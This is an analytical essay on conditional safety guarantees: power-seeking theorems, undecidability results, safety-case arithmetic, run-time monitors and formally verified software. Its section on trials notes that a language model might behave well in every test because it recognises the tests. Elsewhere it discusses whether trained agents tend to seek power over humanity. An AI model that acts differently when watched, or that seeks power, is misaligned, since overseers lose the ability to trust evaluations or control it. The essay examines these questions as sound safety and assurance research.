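The 2022 theorem replaces optimality with retargetability. Suppose that whenever some setting of an agent's parameters leads it to choose shutdown, *n* distinct rearrangements of that setting lead it to choose something else. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead it away from shutdown as towards it. Retargetability is a much weaker premise than optimality, and it covers some agents that do not seek anything. For example, an agent that picks at random between shutdown and two other end states stays on two times out of three. It counts as retargetable,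 so according to the paper's title it tends to "seek power".

Somebody still has to show that real training methods are retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli argue that more powerful methods will be more retargetable, and they label the further step to agents that take power from humanity as speculation. They also admit to using "reward function" somewhat loosely, because training an agent with a reward doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that reward. A later version of the original paper has a similar footnote.

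Krakovna and Kramar try to close this gap by assuming that training picks a goal at random from all the goals that fit the training rewards. Turner objected that trained networks do not behave as if they got their goals this way. Krakovna agreed that the assumption was strong, but preferred a precise assumption, even one that might fail, to an informal account that nobody could test.

Turner had already criticised his own early work in May 2023, in a note added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the blog post that had popularised the theorems. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and said it gave readers a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training.

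Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examines the remaining steps from such theorems to a catastrophe. He argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it reach its goals, still less enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. People want to know what will happen given the choices designers are likely to make, and they can't learn that by counting all possible reward functions.

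This last objection is the strongest, and it applies even if every premise of the theorem is true. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it, agreeing that designers try to specify good rewards but replying that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage dangerous behaviour. That may well be true, but it needs separate evidence. Thorstad's argument is less damaging to the original paper, because Turner and colleagues never claim to prove a catastrophe. It is mainly a problem for people who cite the paper as proof of one.

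### Theorems about what nobody can verify

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. Several recent papers apply these results to AI safety.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide which may run. One program searches for an even number that is not the sum of two primes and opens a safe if it finds one. It is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. Pérez-Acle proves that no set of rules can approve every safe program and no unsafe one if each approval must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

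This undecidability result concerns all possible programs, but an engineer chooses which program to write. A program that only prints one word obviously stops, and researchers have verified the far more complicated seL4 operating system kernel. Undecidability means that a verifier that never makes a mistake must leave some cases unsettled. The gatekeeper can refuse those cases, rejecting some harmless programs but not letting a dangerous one through.

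The word "every" in the title of Pérez-Acle's paper is accurate, and nothing in the opening suggests a larger result than the one he proves. Near the start, he says he is not claiming that deployed agents fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, he found that the difficulty is not typical and comes from programs built to cause it. He also proves that a time limit makes every rule decidable, although the checker may have to run a program for almost all of that time. Even without a time limit, he writes, a gatekeeper can still have a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse.

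*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. The paper defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. A system is trusted if people assume it is safe, and it is an AGI if it has some chance of solving any problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

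The proof uses a program that queries the system about whether the program itself will stop. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. A safe system cannot answer yes, because the answer would then be false, so the program stops. People who trust the system can work this out, but the system can never give that answer. This one program is enough to keep a system from being an AGI, even if the system could do everything else a person can do.

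Few people use "AGI" as Panigrahy and Sharan define it, or mean only truthfulness by "safe", so these terms can suggest more than the theorem proves. But the abstract explains both definitions and adds that real deployments may rely on other, more practical ones. Citing the paper as proof that advanced AI cannot be safe is a misuse of it.

A third paper does overclaim. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system that rewrites itself, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. He concludes that verifiably safe AGI faces "a structural tension between two properties that cannot be jointly maximised", rather than a problem of immature engineering. In the abstract, he writes that lasting certification is possible "only for systems that have stopped evolving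 semantically", meaning systems whose behaviour no longer changes.

Suppose the warehouse robot's planner rewrites itself every night but cannot alter the gatekeeper that controls the brakes. The proof about stopping in time still holds, because it never depended on the planner. Gumbau Mezquita allows for this in his discussion of shields, where he writes that the impossibility "simply does not apply" if the system may make only certain kinds of change. He counts that restriction as a loss of generality, so "general" in his conclusion means free to rewrite anything, including the safety mechanism. A theorem that nobody can guarantee the safety of such a system is much less surprising than the paper's title.

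He also concedes that people can check a single fixed system, and that whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical question. These concessions come later in the paper, so a company that reads only the abstract could cite the paper as a reason not to verify anything.

### VIPER and the meaning of "proof"

In 1991 a dispute over the claim that engineers had proved a computer chip correct nearly reached a British court. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie tells the story in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). In the 1980s, researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses where a fault could kill people. They described it at several levels of detail, from a specification of what each instruction should do down to the logic gates. Proving that each level matched the one above it would show that the gates carried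 out the specification.

Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used a proof program to link the top level to the next one, and partly linked that one to the level below. The designers relied on other methods, including simulation, for the remaining links down to the gates. Publicity for the chip nevertheless presented it as the first commercial microprocessor with a proof that it conformed to its specification. Cohn warned in 1989 that a proof can only relate one description to another. It can't cover the physical chip or show that the specification is what people wanted.

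Charter Technologies, a small company that had bought rights to exploit VIPER commercially, sued the Ministry of Defence. It argued that the ministry had misrepresented the chip by claiming a proof of its design. The ministry contested this, but Charter went out of business before the trial, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof.

The dispute was about the word "proof", not about any fault in the chip. A review for NASA had already found that the formal proof was incomplete, and a logician would say that an incomplete proof proves nothing about the gates. Others defended a broader use of the word. Martyn Thomas, who ran a software company that used formal methods, argued that mathematicians rarely write out every logical step, so a rule that only machine-checked deduction counts as proof would disqualify most of mathematics.

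Thomas's argument doesn't justify the publicity, though he is right about mathematics. When a mathematician skips a step, other mathematicians can usually fill it in, but nobody had filled in the missing links between Cohn's proof and the gates, and simulation covers only the cases somebody runs. A customer would reasonably take "a proof that the chip conforms" to cover the whole chain. Cohn's results were an achievement, but an accurate description of them would have named the levels she had linked.

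### Claiming too little

Researchers who worry about overclaiming can end up claiming too little. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman argues that his fellow researchers often exaggerated how badly language models performed. One of his examples is a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang confused question-answering systems by adding a distracting sentence to the text. Later writers kept citing the result as a weakness of language systems in general, without mentioning that newer systems coped much better. Bowman fears that this kind of reporting damages researchers' credibility and leaves society unprepared for what the systems can do.

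Understating a model's abilities in a safety case can overstate its safety. For example, a developer might argue that its model is incapable of sabotage by citing an older model's failures. This modest-sounding claim can put people in danger if the newer model is more capable.

Readers can also claim too little for a theorem. A reviewer who dismisses every theorem about exact quantities because real systems learn approximations will rightly reject the convergence theorem for tables, since convergence can fail completely once a network replaces the table. But the reviewer will also wrongly reject Singh and Yee's bound, which limits how much an agent loses for a given error in its estimates. Turner's note can be misapplied in a similar way. He wrote it about a post on optimal policies, and in it he credits the 2022 paper with treating reward functions more realistically. Quoting "practically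 irrelevant to alignment" against all theorems about power-seeking ignores the limits of his criticism.

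## How much confidence a conditional guarantee can support

A reviewer who neither dismisses a theorem nor takes it at face value has to work out how much it adds to the case for the warehouse robot. If the robot hits someone, either all the premises held and it failed anyway, or at least one premise was false. So

P(failure) ≤ P(failure given the premises) + P(some premise is false)

The theorem supplies only the first term. Suppose it guarantees at most one collision in a million runs if its premises hold, and the company is 95% sure that they all do. The bound is then 5.0001%. Tightening the guarantee to one in a billion would lower the bound to 5.0000001%, whereas raising confidence in the premises to 99% would lower it to about 1%. The company should therefore spend its next month observing how people move in the aisles rather than improving the theorem.

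The 95% has to cover all the premises at once. If there are five and the company is 95% sure of each, the chance that at least one fails is at most 25%, so all five hold with probability at least 75%. If the premises are independent, the figure is 0.95⁵, or 77%. It could be as high as 95%, but only if the premises always fail together. To be 95% sure of all five without assuming anything about how they are related, the company must be 99% sure of each. To keep the total near one in a million, its doubt about each premise must be around one in five million, which no warehouse inspection can support.

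### When the argument itself may be wrong

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the robot is certain to fail once a premise is false. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the exact version for any argument that a catastrophe is unlikely. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

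They imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument looks solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw. If it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. A flaw is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than reported, because almost any other probability is higher than one in a billion.

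*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the machine would cause a black-hole disaster. The paper concludes that the upper bound on the risk must come mostly from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

The company's 5% also differs from a failure rate. A fleet that fails in 5% of its runs has about 50 collisions per thousand. If the 5% is doubt about a premise that all the robots share, the company has a 95% chance of almost no collisions and a 5% chance of a design that may fail everywhere. Engineers call chance in the world aleatory uncertainty and incomplete knowledge epistemic uncertainty. The company can reduce epistemic uncertainty by finding out more, but adding more robots does not average it out.

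### What trials add

Suppose the robot completes 3,000 independent runs without a collision under ordinary operating conditions. If its true collision rate were 0.1% per run, the chance of seeing no collisions would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs without a collision, so a limit of one in a million requires about three million runs. If one collision occurs, the company needs about 4,700 runs to support the 0.1% limit.

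These trials also leave 5% doubt, but it is less serious than the doubt about the premises. If a premise is false, the theorem sets no limit on the failure rate. With the trials, the rate is very unlikely to be far above the limit, because a robot with a failure rate of 0.3% would complete 3,000 runs without a failure only about once in 8,000 attempts.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, require trials to be representative, with each situation coming up in testing exactly as often as in real operation. They also require that the oracle, which decides whether a trial counts as a success, is sound. They think such testing can support failure rates down to about one in 10,000.

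The warehouse trials could miss that standard in several ways. If someone sprints across an aisle in one of every 10,000 runs, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 runs never include a sprint. Trials in a dry summer don't cover the wet loading bay in November. If the runs come in 30 batches, and all the runs in a batch succeed or fail together because the same people are on shift, the company effectively has 30 trials and a limit of 9.5%. The company also has to start counting runs again whenever it retrains the network.

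It is harder to bound the failure rate of a system that can recognise a test. A language model might behave well in all 3,000 trials because it has detected that they are trials. The result then bounds only how often it fails in situations it identifies as tests, and more trials of the same kind don't help. The developer needs evidence that the model can't distinguish trials from real use, or that it behaves the same way in both when it can.

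### Proof and testing together

Since proofs and tests have different weaknesses, engineers often use both. A British defence standard for software once suggested an argument with two legs, one based on a proof of correctness and the other on statistical testing. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled how much the second leg should increase an expert's confidence.

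The claim in the model is that a safety system fails on fewer than one in a thousand demands. The first leg of the argument is a proof that the system meets its specification. The second is 4,602 tests without a failure, which alone would justify 99% confidence in the claim if the expert fully trusted the test oracle and had no prior opinion about the failure rate. But the specification or the oracle could be wrong.

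In an example that Littlewood and Wright call reasonably plausible, each leg of the argument alone leaves 12% doubt, and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the doubts, as if they were independent, would give 1.4%. Even 4.5% is optimistic, because it is calculated from probabilities that make the oracle more likely to be right when the specification is wrong (71%) than when the specification is right (38%), although the text describes the correctness of the two as positively related. If we make the link positive and equally strong, their formula leaves about 9% doubt.

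We would expect a positive link, because people who misunderstand what a system should do will tend to get both the specification and the oracle wrong. In another example, where the link is positive, adding the proof lowers the doubt left by testing only from 7.4% to 6.2%. The warehouse company would have the same problem if it proved its theorem from a model of the warehouse and then ran its trials in a simulator built from that model, because both legs would fail if the model were wrong.

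A successful proof can even lower confidence. Littlewood and Wright describe an expert whose confidence in a claim rises from 80% to 99.96% after testing, then falls to 96.7% after a proof also succeeds. The expert expected fewer than one system in a hundred to pass a proof against a correct specification, but assumed that any system would pass against an incorrect one. The successful proof therefore makes the expert suspect the specification. Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts hold such extreme beliefs, but the suspicion is sensible. If someone easily proves a very strong safety property of a very complicated system, a reviewer should check whether the property is too weak to matter.

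### A possibly perfect component

Proof and testing combine better when they support different parts of a system. Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems, either of which could shut the reactor down. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. It had to fail no more than once in a thousand demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

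For two ordinary systems, one can't multiply the failure rates. Experiments have shown that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so two systems that each fail once in a thousand demands may fail together much more often than once in a million. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this by asking a different question about the simple system, B. They call it perfect if it would never fail, however long it ran. Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex system, A, fails on a random demand, and *p*_B the probability that B is not perfect. If they assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, then

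P(both fail) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

The multiplication is valid because whether B is perfect does not depend on the demand. Once we know *p*_A, learning that B has a fault somewhere does not change the chance that A fails on this demand.

In practice nobody knows *p*_A and *p*_B, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. An assessor who sees A fail a test may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood the requirements for B too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, treat this link as a problem that the product formula leaves open. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for causes that the two systems share. The total is then *C* + *P*_A × *P*_B, where the capitals stand for the assessor's estimates. With *C* at 10⁻⁵, *P*_A at 10⁻³ and *P*_B at 10⁻², the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Lowering *P*_A and *P*_B to 10⁻⁴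 each would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but *C* would keep the total at about 10⁻⁵. British assessors often refuse to accept any claimed failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for much the same reason.

This formula applies to the warehouse robot if a verified gatekeeper controls the brakes. Suppose the network alone would hit someone once in a thousand runs, and the company is 95% sure that the gatekeeper's program and premises are right for this warehouse. Multiplying the remaining 5% doubt by the network's failure rate gives one in 20,000, which is a thousand times better than 5%. The company gets this improvement by measuring how often the network fails, and doesn't need a better theorem.

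But the 5% has to express doubt about a fixed fact, such as whether anyone in this warehouse ever runs. If the company instead knows that people run during 5% of the robot's trips, all of the network's collisions could happen on those trips, in which case the robot would still hit someone once in 1,000 trips. The two systems also share their sensors. If a sensor fault causes a collision once in 10,000 trips, the total collision rate is three times the product alone.

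### Watching a premise at run time

If a premise is true on some runs and false on others, the company can use a run-time monitor with a cautious fallback, as Ammann proposes. The sum then becomes

P(failure) ≤ P(failure given the premises) + P(a premise fails and the monitor misses it) + P(the monitor responds and the fallback fails)

Suppose the premise about walking speed fails on 5% of runs, and the monitor misses one in 50 of these failures. The second term, the probability of a missed failure, is then 0.1%. If the monitor also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other runs, and the fallback injures someone once in every 1,000 times it is triggered, the third term, the probability of an injury from the fallback, is about 0.006%. Adding the monitor and fallback therefore lowers the bound from 5% to about 0.11%.

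The monitor can help only with premises that the robot can observe, such as one about how fast someone is walking. No sensor can measure whether the network's values are within half a point of the exact ones in every state, so the company's doubt about that premise still counts in full toward the sum.

Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring the claims and assumptions of the safety case, because software usually meets its detailed requirements even when the system as a whole is in danger. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. The computer that controlled fuel transfer was computing correct commands but had lost the ability to send them. A separate device monitored for low fuel, but the aircraft suppressed its warning unless both fuel computers had failed. A safety case would have included a claim about how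 fuel should be distributed among the tanks, and a monitor for that claim could have warned the crew much earlier.

A monitor can also cause an accident. In 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. A monitor had triggered a reset because it was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as impossible and therefore as faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had chosen a poor sign of faulty data. A false alarm usually delays the warehouse robot by only a few seconds, so the company can use a sensitive monitor.

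### Doubt about the proof and doubt about the premises

The calculation so far assumes the theorem is correct, but proofs can contain mistakes too. Rushby distinguishes logical doubt (whether the conclusion follows from what we know) from epistemic doubt (whether what we know is complete and accurate). Ord and colleagues similarly separate an argument's calculations from its theory and model. They estimate the chance of a mistake at about one in a thousand per simple calculation, based partly on studies finding that hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong. At that rate, a proof with a hundred steps has a nearly 10% chance of containing a mistake, though many mistakes are harmless.

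Machine checking removes most of the doubt about the proof but none of the doubt about the premises. It would have caught a faulty step like the one in the debate theorem. The remaining risk is a bug in the checker or a formal statement that doesn't mean what its readers think. If the company has 2% doubt about the proof and 5% about the premises, a machine-checked proof lowers the total from 7% to just over 5%. Any further reduction has to come from better evidence that the premises hold in the warehouse.

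The same separation underlies *Assurance 2.0* (2020), in which Robin Bloomfield and Rushby set out a method of the same name for building and judging safety cases. The method builds on Rushby's earlier demands for deductive reasoning and a search for defeaters. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes three stages. Reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound, then challenge it with defeaters, and only then estimate how confident they are. The conditions under which a step is valid go into a separate "sideclaim", where most of a theorem's premises would belong. Bloomfield and Rushby note that these conditions are often the main source of the remaining doubt.

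Some defeaters will survive the second stage because they are impractical to eliminate. Reviewers may accept one as a residual doubt if its risk, meaning its likelihood combined with its worst consequences, is below a threshold. A doubt above the threshold is significant, and the developer has to deal with it. Minor doubts are acceptable individually, but their number matters, since ten unresolved warnings from a code-analysis tool may be tolerable when a hundred are not. Minor doubts are manageable if their total risk stays below the threshold, and negligible if even many of them together would not matter. A false premise that removes the whole guarantee will usually be significant, unless other evidence shows that the system is safe without the theorem.

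### The dispute over numbers

The percentages for premises in this section are judgements, and some safety engineers think nobody should calculate with them. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods and found implausible results from nine. For two of the other three, they had no worked example they could reproduce.

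Many of the methods take some kind of average, which can hide a fatal gap. If a claim rests on 19 subclaims at 95% and one at zero, the average is still about 90%. In one method, cutting confidence that the hazard list is complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowers confidence that the system is safe only from 90.0% to 86.4%. The result can also depend on how the writer divides the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if the writer splits the first into ten parts at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. Averaging is especially bad for a theorem, which needs every premise to be true. With four premises at 99% and one known to be false, the average is 79%, but the probability that the theorem applies is zero.

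Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these examples don't affect their method, because reviewers would reject a case with a hopeless subclaim at the first stage, before any arithmetic. They call the example with the ten parts contrived, since confidence in each part should change when the writer splits the evidence. They also choose the formula to fit the argument, multiplying the doubts when two kinds of evidence are independent and the confidences when each step depends on the one before.

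The first reply works against glaring gaps but helps less with a premise at 70%, which some reviewers would accept as true and others would not. Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas can also give odd results. In one of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply this by their 90% confidence that the two are adequately diverse and independent, and get 89.5%, which is less than testing alone provided. But even if the two overlap completely, testing still provides 95%, so the overall figure should be about 99%.

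Graydon and Holloway's more basic complaint is that hardly anyone has tested whether the numbers are trustworthy. Across the twelve methods, they found one experiment, with 31 students, and one survey, of 21 safety experts. Bloomfield and Rushby don't answer this complaint, because they support their new method with derivations and worked examples rather than an experiment or a study of past cases.

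Avoiding numbers has its own risks. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the words "fair chance" differently, with disastrous results. But they also recall that before the Challenger space shuttle exploded, its managers relied on numerical estimates while engineers had serious worries that no number expressed. In the March 2026 version, they recommend numbers only as a supplement to logic and the search for defeaters, which still come first. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which describes software for checking assurance cases, similarly says that no single measurement can capture confidence and that reviewers should look separately at the support for a case, the objections to it and the residual doubts.

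In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) observe that frontier AI developers often state their top claims as simply true or false, which is often not possible in practice. They applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model is unable to help with serious cyberattacks. They found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but the attempt could improve the safety case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models play a panel of experts. This makes the process more transparent but doesn't show that the estimates are right.

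One of their claims was that the company would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. This rested on three subclaims, which were that monitoring detects a new kind of attack within a day (48% confidence), staff update the safety case within five more days (81%), and the system goes offline within a day after that (56%). Adding the doubts gives more than 100%, so that method supports no confidence in the claim, while multiplying the confidences gives about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that multiplying is exactly right here, because each estimate already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. But under Bloomfield and Rushby's own rules, a subclaim at 48% should have stopped the assessment before this calculation. The useful result for a developer is that detection is the weakest step.

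For a theorem, adding up the doubts about each premise avoids most of this dispute. The sum needs no weights and no assumption that the premises are independent, and splitting a premise into parts can't hide a gap. The individual doubts are still guesses, so the company should report them separately and show how the total changes if one of them is wrong.

### Theorems whose premises are false

If the company knows that a premise is false, the second term of the sum is 1 and the bound excludes nothing, just as it would if the theorem's error bound were vacuous. Ord and colleagues point out that an incorrect theory can still be adequate. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is false but accurate enough for many purposes, though it is useless for the orbits of electrons. A theorem with a false premise is adequate only if someone can show that the error is small enough for the purpose, as Singh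 and Yee did for errors in estimated values.

Without such a result, the theorem can still help a developer choose between designs. Orseau and Armstrong proved that standard Sarsa learns to take interruptions into account even with a table of values and unlimited training. A developer who wants an agent to ignore interruptions has little reason to hope that using a neural network will fix this. A method that fails in the ideal case might still work in a particular real one, but the failure is a good reason to start with a different method.

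Engineers can also use a theorem to decide what to measure. The company's engineers know from Singh and Yee's bound and the collision bound that they should report the network's average error and also its worst-case error as a fraction of the penalty. This helps them even if the network never comes close to meeting the requirement.

Finally, a theorem can explain a test result and so make it more believable. Suppose the company thinks its design either never hits anyone or does so once in a thousand runs. If it gives "never" a 20% chance, 3,000 runs without a collision raise this to 83%. If a theorem about an idealised version of the robot explains why the design should work, the company might reasonably start at 50%, and the same runs raise this to 95%. But nobody has a method for deciding how far a theorem with false premises should move the starting probability. The company would have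 to defend its 50% another way, for example by showing that the theorem had correctly predicted the results of earlier experiments with networks.

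## How to state a conditional guarantee

The warehouse company now has a theorem, a list of premises and doubts about each premise. Its insurer will see only what the company writes down. Conferences, standards bodies and aviation authorities already have rules for reporting such results, although they wrote most of those rules for other purposes.

### Existing rules

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper and rejects papers without one. Authors must state whether each theoretical result comes with its full set of assumptions and a complete proof. Other items require an abstract that reflects the paper's scope and a discussion of limitations that considers how the assumptions could fail in practice. Nayebi's corrigibility paper of July 2025 would have broken the rule on assumptions, because its theorem didn't list the assumption about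 a truthful message with zero impact. But authors fill in the checklist themselves, and a reviewer would have to read the proof closely to notice a missing assumption. The rule also covers only the paper, so an author can truthfully answer "yes" for a theorem about tables that others will use with neural networks.

Engineers who draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation have three symbols for this kind of information. A context element describes the setting, a justification explains why a step is reasonable, and an assumption is what the community standard calls "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". The company could attach the assumption "people walk no faster than 1.5 metres per second" to its claim about the route planner, and it would then apply to everything below that claim in the diagram. A reviewer couldn't tell from the symbol whether the company had measured walking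 speeds, guessed them, or knew that people sometimes run. If the company has evidence, it should draw the premise as a claim with the evidence underneath. The standard is voluntary, and nobody checks how people use the symbols.

Aviation has the strictest rule. DO-333 (2011), a supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, allows a manufacturer to replace some tests with proofs. The manufacturer must show that its method is sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. It must also describe and justify every assumption behind each analysis, such as those about the processor or the range of the input data. The American and European authorities accept DO-333 as a way to show compliance, and they can refuse certification if the justification is poor. But the standard was designed for software in which engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement,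 and they can't do that for a neural network's weights. The justifications also go into certification files that the public doesn't see.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its guidelines on differential privacy, SP 800-226 (2025), for people who have to judge somebody else's claim. The guidelines arrange the questions in a pyramid, with ε and the unit of privacy at the top and the matters they depend on, such as security and the threat model, lower down. The unit matters a great deal. If a taxi company promises an ε of 1 per trip, the guarantee for a passenger with 20 trips in the data weakens to an ε of 20, which lets the passenger's records make an outcome up to 485 million times as likely. The guidelines are not binding, and NIST doesn't certify anyone's claim.

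*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a survey by Natalia Ponomareva and colleagues, makes the more specific recommendation that developers report the assumptions behind their privacy calculation and whether these held in training. Its example is a calculation that assumes Poisson sampling when the training data was actually shuffled.

Hardly any of these rules require a writer to explain what follows if a premise is false. The NeurIPS item on limitations comes closest, but it calls for general reflection rather than an explanation for each premise.

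### What verified software projects disclose

The developers of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, publish a list of what their proof assumes. They assume that the hardware works as specified, that several hundred lines of hand-written assembly code are correct, and that the start-up code leaves the kernel in the right initial state. They also assume that devices able to write directly to memory are absent or well behaved. Their proof of confidentiality further assumes that the hardware model includes every channel that can leak information. The developers write that they know this assumption is false because, for example, a program can leak secrets through its timing. The proof therefore covers only the channels in the model. Few projects publish an assumption they know to be false and explain how it limits the conclusion.

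The list of assumptions gets shorter as the proofs improve. Heiser (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, announced that the proof for RISC-V, a family of processors, now extended to the machine code. The earlier proof covered only the C code, so anyone relying on it also had to trust the compiler. Heiser describes the machine code as "proved to be correct against the kernel's specification", which states both what was proved correct and what it was checked against. Publicity for the VIPER chip did not state both.

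Lists like this show testers where to look. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Such systems run on several computers that have to stay consistent with each other. By reading code and testing, they found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. A Verdi server that crashed while updating its saved state could lose data, and Chapar gave inconsistent results when the network delivered a packet twice.
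- Three were in specifications. The one for IronFleet, for example, did not rule out carrying out the same request twice.
- Two were in the verification tools, one of which could accept an incorrect program if something interrupted the prover.

Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the protocols themselves, the part the proofs covered. They then built a tool to test the assumptions, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. This is the best available evidence that writing premises down is useful, although they designed the tool after seeing the bugs.

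Other researchers have also found faults in code that a proof did not cover. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with random programs and found hundreds of bugs. In CompCert, a verified compiler, the wrong results came only from parts that the proof did not cover. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar test in 2026 of a data-compression program verified in the proof language Lean. The test found faults in the unproved code that reads archive files and in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

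A company that announces a proof may leave readers to find the limits of what it covers. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced a joint project to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" (software components) of its virtual machine, which runs programs and produces cryptographic evidence that they ran correctly. Gunton, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, explained that the work established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. He also described known limitations and further gaps that were discovered only later. Axiom, which verified circuits for two standard hash functions, states the conditions alongside the claim. It says that its proofs rule out a whole class of vulnerabilities, then adds that this "rests upon the correctness of the trusted computing base", meaning everything that the proof relies on without proving, and lists the parts.

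In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) proposes a wording rule that would prevent many overclaims. Under this rule, people should write that they have verified certain properties of a system, not the system itself, and list what they proved, what they trusted and what they left unproved. He argues that people could once be less careful because proofs took so much work. Reviewers studied the few verified systems at length, and others built on them. AI now produces far more proofs than anyone can examine this way. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, similarly write that the bottleneck has moved from finding proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Their company sells help with those choices, but the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found support their claim.

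### The proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported proofs about 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs use). They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding random inputs to such libraries through small test programs. The proofs cover every input up to a limit, including any that random testing would miss.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says in its summary line that Claude "formally proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries". This passes Keles's test because it refers to properties and to compiled code. The report also has a chapter on limitations, which Keles credits Anthropic with stating. The introduction is less precise, because it calls for ways to prove that code "is free of bugs" and presents formal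 verification as a method that could guarantee this, even though a program that never crashes can still return the wrong answer.

The best short account of the premises is in a news story. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, if:

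- the program starts from one of 239 specified entry points;
- the input is smaller than 64 MB;
- the program runs on a single thread, doing one thing at a time, and includes all its code in one file;
- it has a fixed amount of memory;
- Linux and the RISC-V processor behave as modelled.

The guarantee does not cover an application that calls one of these libraries from two threads at once, or a function that none of the test programs calls. Where Claude repaired bugs, the proof covers the repaired version, not the copy that people may already have installed.

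The premise about the processor is easy to overlook, because most desktop computers and servers have x86 processors. The same library compiled for x86 is a different program. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) notes that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. He announces a proof for x86 and states its scope in the subtitle, which says that the proof covers the behaviour of a Linux process running one kind of compiled program.

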